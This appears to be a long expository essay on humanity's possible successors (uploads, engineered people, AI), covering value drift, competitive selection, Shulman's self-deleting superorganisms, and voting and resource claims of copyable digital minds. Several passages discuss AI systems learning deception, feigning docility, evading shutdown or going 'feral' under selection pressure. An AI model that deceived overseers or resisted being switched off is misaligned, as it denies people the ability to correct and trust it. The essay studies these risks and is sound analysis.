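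This result makes human control over which AI systems survive less reassuring. Dog breeders have produced friendly dogs because they can tell fairly easily whether a dog is friendly. A breeder who could not tell a friendly dog from one that was good at seeming friendly would breed both. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems and adaptation to human behavior, so it does not show how quickly deception would spread in practice.

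### Whether human descendants would drift just as far

Human values would keep changing even without uploads or AI. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that culture used to evolve much as species do. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. When one adopted harmful customs, it soon fell to war, famine or disease, and its neighbours replaced it. Most of these cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single worldwide elite culture that changes quickly and is in little danger of dying out. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson said in a 2024 talk that selection between cultures matters more than change within them, and that there are now far fewer cultures to select from.

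Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Some of it is random, and some is a predictable return to older habits, such as more leisure and less religion, as the pressures that turned foragers into farmers relax. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others. He notes that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling every twenty years. A group of 300,000 that grew at this rate for three centuries, without losing members, would number nearly ten billion.

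Cultural drift in Hanson's sense is a move away from what helps a culture last, while value drift is a move away from what its earlier members would endorse. A change can be one without being the other. Many people are glad to live in a society with small families, even if that society eventually shrinks. If the Amish became most of humanity, the change would be adaptive, but most people alive today would probably regard it as value drift. Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants should want those descendants to be adaptive. But descendants who cared about none of the same things would achieve nothing on that person's behalf, even if they lasted forever.

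This helps explain why Hanson worries about cultural drift but is relaxed about AI systems with strange values. He suspects that much of the fear of these systems is partisan. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he accuses people of treating AI systems as an alien "other", partly out of prejudice against metal minds and partly out of fear of change.

Hanson (2025) develops this charge in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he paraphrases their argument, how a mind is trained tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar, but hardly anyone could have predicted that they would invent sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. Similarly, the argument goes, nobody can predict what today's AI systems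 will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. Minds that feel joy are also rare among possible minds, so these systems probably wouldn't be happy either.

Hanson objects that the same reasoning applies to human descendants. Selection and upbringing will change them too, and the changed ones will eventually be far more powerful than anyone who stays as people are now. They too would then be joyless and would kill everyone weaker than themselves. Hanson finds this absurd and concludes that something must be wrong with the reasoning.

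Hanson's objection succeeds against the argument as he paraphrases it. But the passages he quotes from the book also say that an AI would have a psychology almost wholly unlike anything that evolution and culture have produced in humans. If that is true, the argument applies much less to human descendants, whose brains develop from roughly the same genes as ours. Hanson doubts that the difference is so large, because culture makes humans very pliable. Human cultures have produced people as different as monks and pirates, but all of them started out as babies who needed affection. An AI system might not share that need, although training on human writing may give it many human concerns.

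Some of the people Hanson has spoken to reply that AI systems might change faster than human descendants would. Hanson sees no reason to care about clock time, because he thinks the relevant measure is how quickly the creatures concerned experience events. But clock time matters a great deal to people alive today, because AI systems that developed monstrous values within ten years could hurt them, while human descendants who changed as much over a thousand years could not.

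In the comments beneath the review, Falk Lieder argues that something like a fondness for sucralose was predictable, because creatures evolve rough detectors for things they need, and imitations can set these off. Erich Grunewald answers that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Both could be right, since developers may be able to foresee that an AI system will come to want some imitation of what they rewarded without being able to say which one.

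Carlsmith thinks Hanson may exaggerate how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us, and infers too quickly that AI systems will share human values from the claim that they will fit into the human economy. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that without any AI, human descendants would come to have values we would find worthless even on full reflection. Someone who cares about the future would then have a reason to worry about human descendants too, and would still have reason to worry about AI.

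In the conversation with Grace, as Lantz paraphrases it, Hanson defends letting descendants go their own way. He says our ancestors took the same risk with us, and that stopping our descendants would be neither feasible nor fair. If the computer industry of 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like, he argues, the results would have been poor. He would also prefer strange descendants who spread through the galaxy to familiar ones who stay in the solar system and slowly decay. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling future people, but he doesn't think influencing which people come to exist is the same as brainwashing them. If someone diverts a rolling boulder from a button that will create Sally to one that will create Bill, they haven't tampered with Sally's mind.

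Hanson's argument shows that people who fear AI systems merely because their values will differ from ours should fear their own distant descendants for the same reason, but it doesn't show that either fear is mistaken. Carlsmith's reply shows that consistency can lead to more worry as easily as to less, but it doesn't show that the values of human descendants would drift that far, or that anyone could prevent it. Neither argument establishes how much further the values of AI systems would drift. If human descendants would keep 70 per cent of what someone cares about and AI successors only 20 per cent, that difference would be enough for the person to worry more about AI without being partisan.

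## Whether competition removes what humans value

Value drift could take successors in any direction, but competition might push them in one direction in particular. People devote a great deal of time and money to things that don't help them get ahead, such as jokes, bedtime stories and visits to graves. A successor who cared about none of these could put the same time and money into growing. The worry that such successors would prevail rests on three premises:

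1. Successors will keep competing for resources.
2. While they compete, traits that use up resources without making their bearers more competitive become rarer.
3. Some of what humans value consists of such traits.

If all three are true, some of what humans value will become rarer. It might shrink only as a share of a growing whole, as the reluctant uploads did even as their numbers grew, or it might disappear. Nick Bostrom describes two worlds where it has disappeared.

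### Minds for hire and endless work

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, engineers learn to isolate the parts of an upload's mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. One such part, or module, might do arithmetic, and another might put thoughts into words. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. If several standards survive, some modules may specialise in translating between them.

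Suppose Ana, the upload who works as a contract lawyer, rents time on an arithmetic module to do her accounts because that is cheaper than keeping up the skill herself. Next she hires a language module to draft her letters, and then an executive module that scans her goals and manages her assets to achieve them. Each purchase saves money. Eventually, modules hired under contract do everything Ana used to do, guided by a list of her goals, and possibly nobody is conscious of any of it. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking enjoy it, but more efficient uploads gradually replace them.

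The scenario depends on whether mental modules can work well without being closely fitted to one another, an engineering question that nobody can answer yet. If a mathematics module, for example, works well only with language and executive modules that fit it closely, the most efficient unit might be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another. The winners might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or minds as complex as ours but organised quite differently.

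Complexity alone would not make these winners worth caring about. A multinational corporation is in some ways more complex than any of its employees, but people generally assume that it has no feelings of its own, and they close it down without remorse once it stops being useful. A society made up only of such structures would be rich but contain no one who feels anything, which is the outcome Bostrom fears.

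In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but have no life beyond their work. Much of the meaning in human life arguably comes from things people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, art, sport, food, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the best way to spread might be endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

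Such workers might not be miserable. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either trait could make a good worker, and the argument from competition gives no reason to expect one over the other. Even if the workers were content, Bostrom would regard their world as radically impoverished. Someone who thinks only happiness matters might disagree, but would have to hope that selection happened to favour joy.

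Bostrom argues against the view, which some people may hold, that whoever wins such a competition deserves the world's resources. If a plague killed every mammal, he says, the germ would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think its victory was a good thing.

### Whether competition will continue

Life in rich countries seems to count against the argument. People there take holidays, write poetry and have small families, and no harder-working rival has replaced them. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which people's inherited desires no longer suit the conditions they live in. For example, a man who wanted as many children as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do this, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children rather than a desire for descendants.

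If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom would expect natural selection to bring people's behaviour closer to what maximises reproduction. People might evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of contraception, though cultural change might have the same effect sooner. He cites research in which Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35 per cent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. That people have leisure today is therefore weak evidence that leisure can survive long competition.

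Assadi gives two further reasons to think that competition is only temporarily weak. People now have far more wealth than they need to survive, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology has also changed so quickly that few institutions have stayed advantageous long enough to replace their rivals. If progress slowed, the most competitive institutions would have time to spread. Assadi concedes that some practices that seem disadvantageous are widespread today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer.

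Competition has already transformed human life in a way that few people would have chosen. According to Assadi, farming spread largely because it produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farming communities could therefore support more people and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or start farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it for humanity.

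This example shows that competition can impose a way of life on people who would have preferred another. It is weaker evidence that competition removes whatever people value, because farmers still sang, joked and loved their children. But farmers had inherited the same kind of brain as the foragers, and genes change slowly. Successors who could edit their own minds might lose the capacity for music in less time than farming took to spread across a continent.

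Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. It might be avoided by a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, or weapons that favoured defence so heavily that communities could safely ignore their rivals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that no world government will exist, a 60 per cent chance in that case that cooperation will also fail, and a 60 per cent chance, if both are missing, that defence won't be strong enough. The chance that all three will be missing is then about 22 per cent. Anyone who believes that competition would prevail without them should put the chance of an evolutionary future at least that high. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Dismissing the first premise therefore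 requires being very confident that at least one of these safeguards will exist.

### Copies that accept deletion

The wish to stay alive can also be a competitive disadvantage. An upload who refuses to be deleted continues to occupy hardware even when a fresher copy could use it better. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for ant colonies.

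Human workers get tired, bored and distracted. A superorganism could save a copy of one member at her most alert, start a new copy from that file for each short task, and delete the new copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer project, a copy could first learn the background, and the group could then save that copy and start new ones from it for each part of the work.

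The group could also improve its members by experiment. It might teach a million copies by different methods, keep the few who learned best, and delete the rest. It could alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. A group whose members objected to deletion could not sustain many such failures.

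Uploads could join a superorganism without holding unusual beliefs. Some might think of deletion as losing only a few hours of memories. Others might regard it as death but accept it because another copy would take up their projects, much as a soldier may be willing to die for her country. Loyalty among copies could also be self-reinforcing. An upload who made two copies and cared equally about both would want them to care equally about each other, and might train them to do so.

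Shulman expects that superorganisms would need only a modest advantage to outbid everyone else in a market where wages barely covered the cost of hardware. Uploads who refused deletion and lived on their wages could no longer afford the hardware they needed to exist. A country might ban superorganisms, but a rival that allowed them could soon become strong enough to disarm it if economies doubled every few weeks.

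Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. If the inhabitants were ordinary individuals, each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies like those it deletes every day, and could replace them as it used the spoils to build new hardware.

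The same loyalty could make a tyranny permanent. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal officer, perhaps enough to assign one to watch each resident, and replace every copy before her opinions could change. Such officers could enforce a liberal constitution just as reliably, and could also make treaties easier to keep. Two states that distrusted each other could form inspection teams from copies of both sides' officers, allow them to send only short, public messages, and regularly restore them to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets.

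Shulman thinks superorganisms would make it easier for a single power to govern the world, an arrangement Bostrom calls a singleton. This would raise the risk of a world government with terrible values, but it could also end the competition that threatens values. Without such a government, uploads might have to accept any alteration that raised their output, even if it could drive them mad or change what they cared about.

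Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow so large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that both evolution and human organisations have achieved much more agreement on values in small units than in large ones. The parts of a brain share aims more fully than the members of a family, and the members of a firm more fully than the citizens of a nation. Copies who do different jobs will adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge everything they learn into one mind. If the group keeps restarting everyone from the same file, it loses these adaptations, and the copy who is best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist.

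Hanson adds that humans have already evolved over a long time to be loyal to their teams, so making them much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He also thinks that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values. Before copying herself, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay for hardware. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies. He concedes that identically trained copies would coordinate a little better than other workers.

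This is a good reply to the idea that superorganisms would inevitably take over the world. It is less convincing about war, because no court can force two hostile states to honour a contract. It also offers little comfort to someone who values the wish to go on living, because Hanson's copies would have to accept an early death too. He expects some selection for uploads who accept it peacefully, though much less than a superorganism would need.

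### Whether good values are a handicap

Someone can care about something without spending resources on it now, which casts doubt on the second premise, even though it seems almost true by definition. An upload who loved music could work as hard as any rival for a thousand years and only then build a concert hall, so her love of music need not put her at a disadvantage during that time.

A strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain symmetrical games can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make a harmless extra move and then use the same strategy. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies this reasoning to competition between humans and AI. He supposes that AI systems with aims of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. He credits Jessica Taylor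 with an argument that humans could then expect to direct about 99 per cent of the universe's resources in the long run.

In the argument, humans are divided into 99 groups, each starting with as much as the AI systems have. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems do, none of the hundred parties has an advantage. Each can expect to end up with a hundredth of the total, so humans keep their 99 per cent. This assumes that people with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. Their own labour need not be competitive, but they would need AI systems that served them as well as other AI systems served themselves.

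Even if the strategy-stealing assumption is true, people are more likely to keep their values than to live the life they want. Our music lover still plans to build a concert hall, but she spends a thousand years in something like All-Work-And-No-Fun, and if the competition never ends, she never builds the hall. Bostrom points out that powers that expected to lose might give up worthwhile activities even before their rivals overtook them. In that case, these activities would disappear through strategy stealing itself.

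Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that the assumption may well be false. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal, even when a rival wins by doing so. The most effective strategy may involve tyranny or suffering, which they would find terrible even if they won. They may have to protect fragile biological humans, or devote more resources than their rivals to preventing value drift. They may also stop to think while someone more reckless acts.

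Carlsmith worries most about agents he calls locusts, which value growth and consuming resources for their own sake. He imagines them burning most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. A music lover who did the same would destroy the material for her concert halls, and a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would destroy the material for its paperclips.

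If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a small gain in speed could make a large difference. Suppose two fleets leave Earth at the same time, one at 90 per cent of the speed of light and the other at 90.9 per cent. The faster fleet reaches a star 1,000 light years away 11 years before the slower one, and it reaches every other star first too, so the slower fleet gets nothing.

Physics may make this competition less severe. Nothing can travel faster than light, so once everyone was close to that limit, burning another galaxy would add very little speed. A music lover who reached a star first might also be able to defend it with few resources, because attackers would have to bring everything they needed across enormous distances. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on these questions. He also admits that it is slightly unfair to search through all possible values for one that outcompetes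 good values, because nobody may ever hold the values that would win.

Successors could gradually become more like locusts if those who enjoyed power for its own sake kept gaining more of it. Assadi describes settlers in space who slowly lose every aim except making more settlers, much as whales lost their feet. This process need not favour a simple love of reproduction. In Hanson's scenario, uploads who copied themselves because they liked having copies eventually lost their wealth, so a successful locust would also have to know when to save.

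Locusts are a different problem from a race that every party would prefer to stop. Suppose the music lover and the paperclip maximiser are both burning galaxies because each fears the other will get ahead. Both would have more left if they slowed down together, so both would gain from an agreement if each could trust the other to keep it. An arms race can have the same structure, with two countries building weapons that neither would want if the other had none. Better ways of making and checking promises might end such a race, but they wouldn't stop a locust, which wants to burn the galaxy and so has nothing to gain from an agreement.

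The spread of agriculture seems closer to a race of this kind. Many early farmers might have been glad to return to foraging if all their neighbours had done the same, but they had no way to arrange this. If future competition is mostly like this, better communication and trust could preserve much of what humans value. Carlsmith is optimistic about ending many such races. He thinks locusts would require much harsher measures, such as preventing anyone from creating them, and the degree of control this would take frightens him.

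### What might survive because it is useful

The third premise would be false if everything humans value also helped them to compete. Art and play may have done so in the past. Disequilibrium can't explain them, because people danced and joked long before they had modern technology. One evolutionary explanation is that such displays are hard-to-fake signals. A sickly peacock can't grow an enormous tail, so a peahen who prefers big tails will tend to find a healthy mate. In the same way, a witty poem may be evidence of a quick mind. If successors also needed to prove their qualities to one another, they might keep writing poems.

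Bostrom gives three answers to this hope. First, many natural displays exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they would reproduce by copying. Second, successors might have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and a future auditor might examine a client's mind directly. Third, some displays aren't worth preserving. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and some men prove their toughness through gang violence. Future signals might resemble "the toad's monosyllabic croak" more than a nightingale's song.

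The answer about mates is the weakest of these, because people also use displays to impress allies and rivals, and uploads would still have both. Auditing is a more serious threat to art. An audit could show that someone is able to write a brilliant poem, so they would not have to write one to prove it.

Competition may preserve other things that people value because they are useful. Carlsmith argues that even locusts would have to build spaceships and solve unfamiliar problems, so intelligence and knowledge would probably keep growing. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings, competition could hardly remove it from capable agents. Cooperation often pays off, so something like friendship might survive among equals, although this would give the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. A world of competitors might also be as varied as a rainforest,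 with new strategies appearing all the time. Carlsmith treats these as open questions and still thinks that unrestrained competition could turn out very badly.

If every capable mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, the Mindless Outsourcers scenario becomes much less likely, but All-Work-And-No-Fun does not, because its workers are already conscious. Even when something valuable is also useful, competition preserves only as much of it as gives an advantage. An employer who finds that a fifteen-minute break raises output has a reason to allow fifteen minutes, but not a whole afternoon. People also care for dying parents who will never be able to return the help. The third premise requires only that humans value more of these things than competition would reward, which is hard to deny.

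### Whether selection makes AI selfish

Uploads would begin with human desires, whereas selection could shape AI systems that never had them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds.

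He then argues that selfish systems would spread fastest. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent might also spread because it only appeared useful, or because its owners had come to depend on it and couldn't easily switch it off. AI generations could pass in minutes, so these traits might become common before people could react.

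Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons animals help each other would lead AI systems to help humans. Favours make sense between partners who can return them, but humans might have as little to offer advanced AI systems as ravens have to offer us. Animals sacrifice themselves for relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Groups of cooperators often beat groups of cheats, but a group of AI systems might do better without any human members. He accepts that AI systems might discover moral truths by reasoning, but this would protect humans only if those truths were good for humans and the systems acted on them.

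Hendrycks counts an AI system's behaviour as selfish if it helps the system spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. A program that takes over a clerk's job could therefore be selfish without being hostile. Competition will plausibly favour AI systems that are selfish in this sense, but the catastrophe he fears would more likely come from systems that pursue power or their own survival against human wishes. Showing that competition will favour those systems requires a further argument.

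In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich raise the related objection that the effect of selection depends on who or what does the selecting. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too. In the wild, animals that grab resources and protect themselves tend to leave more offspring. But people have bred many kinds of dogs to be meek and obedient, and have often killed dogs that attacked humans. Selection by people can be as ruthless as selection in the wild and still produce the opposite of selfishness.

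They therefore consider domestication a better model for AI development so far. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. GPT-5's developers decided what to build and release; the model did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers could also redesign a system completely or borrow ideas from a competitor, which makes AI development less like the gradual branching of species.

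Boudry and Friederich conclude only that nobody has yet made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish, power-hungry AI, not that AI will be safe. They stress that domesticated animals can be dangerous, since breeders have produced fighting dogs. An army could likewise select AI systems for their ability to kill while keeping complete control over which ones it copied. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money.

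Hendrycks had already answered part of this objection in an appendix. He doubts that the difference between natural and artificial selection matters much when developers are under pressure, because they choose what will keep them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. A careful developer could breed unselfish systems, but others might build more selfish ones that performed better. Once people depended on those systems, it might be too late to withdraw them.

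Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, largely under strict regulation. They admit that AI has many more uses than either technology and is harder to understand, but they point out that breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about DNA.

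These comparisons are only partly reassuring. Passengers notice plane crashes and can die in them, so they have good reason to choose a safer airline. But a company whose AI agent quietly breaks the law may please its customers while harming other people. Tameness is also easier to check than honesty, and in Harris's model of self-designing AI, selection can favour deception along with usefulness.

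Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might only pretend to be docile. They answer that a system that did this to protect itself would already have to be selfish, so its deception couldn't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to some accounts of scheming machines, but Hendrycks also describes a route to deception that requires no selfishness at the start. If people reward an AI system for answers they believe to be true, and they are sometimes wrong, the system may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

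They also suggest, more tentatively, that blind selection will matter less as intelligence grows, because very intelligent AI systems would plan their own development. But planning doesn't end competition. In Bostrom's scenario, uploads deliberately choose to hire each module, and those who decline lose out to those who accept. Foragers who took up farming presumably planted their fields deliberately too, but they couldn't control whether their neighbours farmed.

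## Votes, rights and power when citizens can be copied or enhanced

Successors who could not outcompete humans in the market might still take over a democracy by outvoting everyone else. A majority can usually raise taxes and rewrite land law legally, and a large enough majority can amend the constitution. Uploads could become a majority by copying themselves. Engineered people would multiply too slowly to do this, but some philosophers fear that they would have, or believe they had, rights that override those of ordinary humans.

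### One upload and a vote for every copy

Suppose a country with 100 million human voters grants citizenship to Ana, the upload who works as a contract lawyer, and gives each of her copies a vote. The number of Anas doubles every week.

| Week | Anas | Their share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1% |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 14% |
| 26 | 67.1 million | 40% |
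| 27 | 134 million | 57% |

The Anas would barely affect a national result for the first twenty weeks, but by week 27 they could outvote everybody else. They could decide a close election sooner. If the humans split 51 to 49 between two parties, the margin is 2 million votes, and by week 21 there are more than 2 million Anas.

The copies would need to run only on polling day. At the earlier figure of $5,000 a year for an upload's hardware and electricity, running 134 million Anas for that day would cost about $1.8 billion, if someone could rent the computers. By comparison, Elon Musk spent $44 billion on Twitter, as Hughes points out in an essay that treats the political power of billionaires as a present danger. A rich backer who liked Ana's opinions would not have to persuade her copies, because they would already share her opinions. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning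 Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society will have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

Each copy would think, work and live under the laws just as its original did, which counts against the simplest answer, refusing copies the vote. Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination", under which two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They add that equal status does not always require equal treatment, since parents may favour their own children over equally important strangers. A country could therefore accept that Ana's copies matter as much as she does and still look for a fair way to limit their votes.

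### What each remedy gives up

In 1994, Hanson expected that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests testing whether such a change is fair by asking whether humans would accept it if they could duplicate themselves. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would, because elections would otherwise go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

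One remedy is to give each lineage, meaning an original and all her copies, a single vote. Ana would then gain no voting power by copying herself, since 134 million Anas would share one vote. Hanson thought that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. But the rule would disadvantage copies who have grown apart. After fifty years, one Ana might own a mine and another might lead its striking workers, and they would still share one vote, while human twins who agree about everything have two.

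Lineages with no human original are also easy to multiply, because a developer could alter an AI model slightly and register the result as a new lineage. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca that finds a similar weakness in company law. If AI systems could be legal persons with limited liability, owners could create them at almost no cost and divide one business among many of them. Minimum capital requirements for each one would then become ineffective.

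A government could instead ration copying and let every existing mind vote. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas of permits, or requiring each parent to post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs. This keeps voters equal, but it takes away a freedom to reproduce that humans have. A modest allowance would also only delay uploads becoming the majority, because they don't age. If a million uploads each made one copy every twenty-five years, and the copies did the same, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 325 years.

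Enforcing the limit would be intrusive, and Bostrom and Shulman accept in the 2023 paper that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest digital inspectors that forget what they saw, much like those Shulman proposed for treaties. Hanson expected some people to copy themselves anyway, either secretly or in a country that allowed it. Bostrom and Shulman would consider limiting the political power of copies that result from illegal mass replication. That would reduce the incentive to make them, but it would also penalise the copies for what their maker did.

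Voting rights could also depend on when a mind came into being. An eighteen-year wait, like the one for human children, would give other voters time to respond. If they did nothing, all 134 million Anas could vote during the nineteenth year. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience the wait as 18,000 years. A fixed cut-off date would prevent the surge, but it would also deny the vote to every human baby born later. The law could exempt babies, but it would then discriminate by origin.

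With separate chambers, humans would elect one house and successors the other, and a bill would need the approval of both. Humans could then block a hostile land tax however many Anas there were. Successors would have grounds to complain, because once humans were one in a thousand of the population, one human vote would count as much as 999 successor votes. Somebody would also have to decide which house a partly enhanced citizen belonged to. Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves the seats in one house of its parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Roma man and a Jewish man whom this rule barred from standing. A single prolific upload could still take over the successors' house, so that house would also need one of the other remedies.

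A country would have to adopt its preferred remedy early and make it hard to repeal. Ana's copies go from 1 per cent of the vote to a majority in seven weeks, far less time than a constitutional amendment usually takes.

Copying also complicates citizens' duties. Hanson asks which copies should be held responsible for a crime that one of them commits. He thinks punishing the whole family of copies would be workable, though perhaps not ideal, with fines where possible so that the family could buy insurance. The threat of personal punishment may not deter a copy who is ready to sacrifice herself for her group, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that legal sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created the group.

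### Minds with stronger claims than humans

Even without a vote, digital minds might be entitled to more than humans are. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a super-patient if its interests count for more than a human's because it has a higher moral status. The idea of a super-beneficiary comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, would seemingly have to let it consume everybody. Shulman and Bostrom focus on super-beneficiaries because the argument for them needs only the less controversial assumption that a digital mind could matter as much as a human.

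"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do. Some require only humanlike minds on cheap hardware. A large population of such minds would have large combined claims on resources, and each mind would cost less to sustain than a human. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favoring the digital minds in a shortage. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a thousand years of life in each calendar year. If companies replaced minds as often as they now replace software, many would die young although they could have lived for centuries, which might give them an especially strong claim to help.

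Engineers could also redesign what minds feel. Evolution has limited human pleasure, so people enjoy food less once they are full, and most pleasures fade with repetition. It may also have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy these limits, and might build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pains.

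If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could guarantee a mind's well-being by making it want only that there be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would say that such an odd wish doesn't count. A mind with superhumanly strong desires is harder to define, because choices show only how much someone wants one thing compared with another. If all of Ana's desires became a thousand times stronger, she would choose as before, so her choices alone can't show that she wants anything more than Ben does.

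Well-being might also include goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, and digital minds could have more of these because they need not tire or lose interest. Minds could also differ in size. If welfare grows faster than the resources minds need as they get bigger, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows more slowly, swarms of tiny ones would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

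Most of these routes fail if digital minds feel nothing. But they rest on different theories of what makes a life go well, so rejecting one theory does not rule them all out.

Rejecting utilitarianism does not remove the problem either. Suppose the government of Ana's country spends $2 trillion a year on a basic income, which gives each of its 100 million humans $20,000. If every Ana also qualifies, the payment falls to about $5,400 by week 28. That still covers an Ana's $5,000 running costs, but few humans could live on it. Allocating the money by how much each recipient would benefit would be worse for humans, since the same amount might pay for a day of life for a human or a year for a digital mind.

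Humans could argue for favoring their own kind, much as states now give more to their citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. They also doubt that loyalty to one's own community would exclude digital minds for long, because a digital assistant might know someone better than most of that person's fellow citizens do.

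### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who counts every mind's welfare would find the third policy almost exactly as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think an ordinary human might find it at least 90 per cent as good as the first. If digital labour multiplied the world's wealth a million times, for example, the human share would still be a hundred times today's total wealth.

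A small share is worth less to humans when the thing being divided is in fixed supply. A 0.01 per cent share of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Wales. Humans would do better to take their share close to home and leave the rest of the universe to the successors. The 2023 paper notes that utilitarians of this kind don't care where or when good things happen and could be content with distant galaxies, which makes such a division easier to imagine.

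In that paper, Bostrom and Shulman are also more generous to humans. They think there is a plausible case for giving everyone at least a fantastically good life, a weaker one for giving everyone at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and a still weaker one for giving present humanity a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. The second would total only 0.0008 per cent for eight billion people, far less than 10 per cent, even if all three proposals would make everyone rich.

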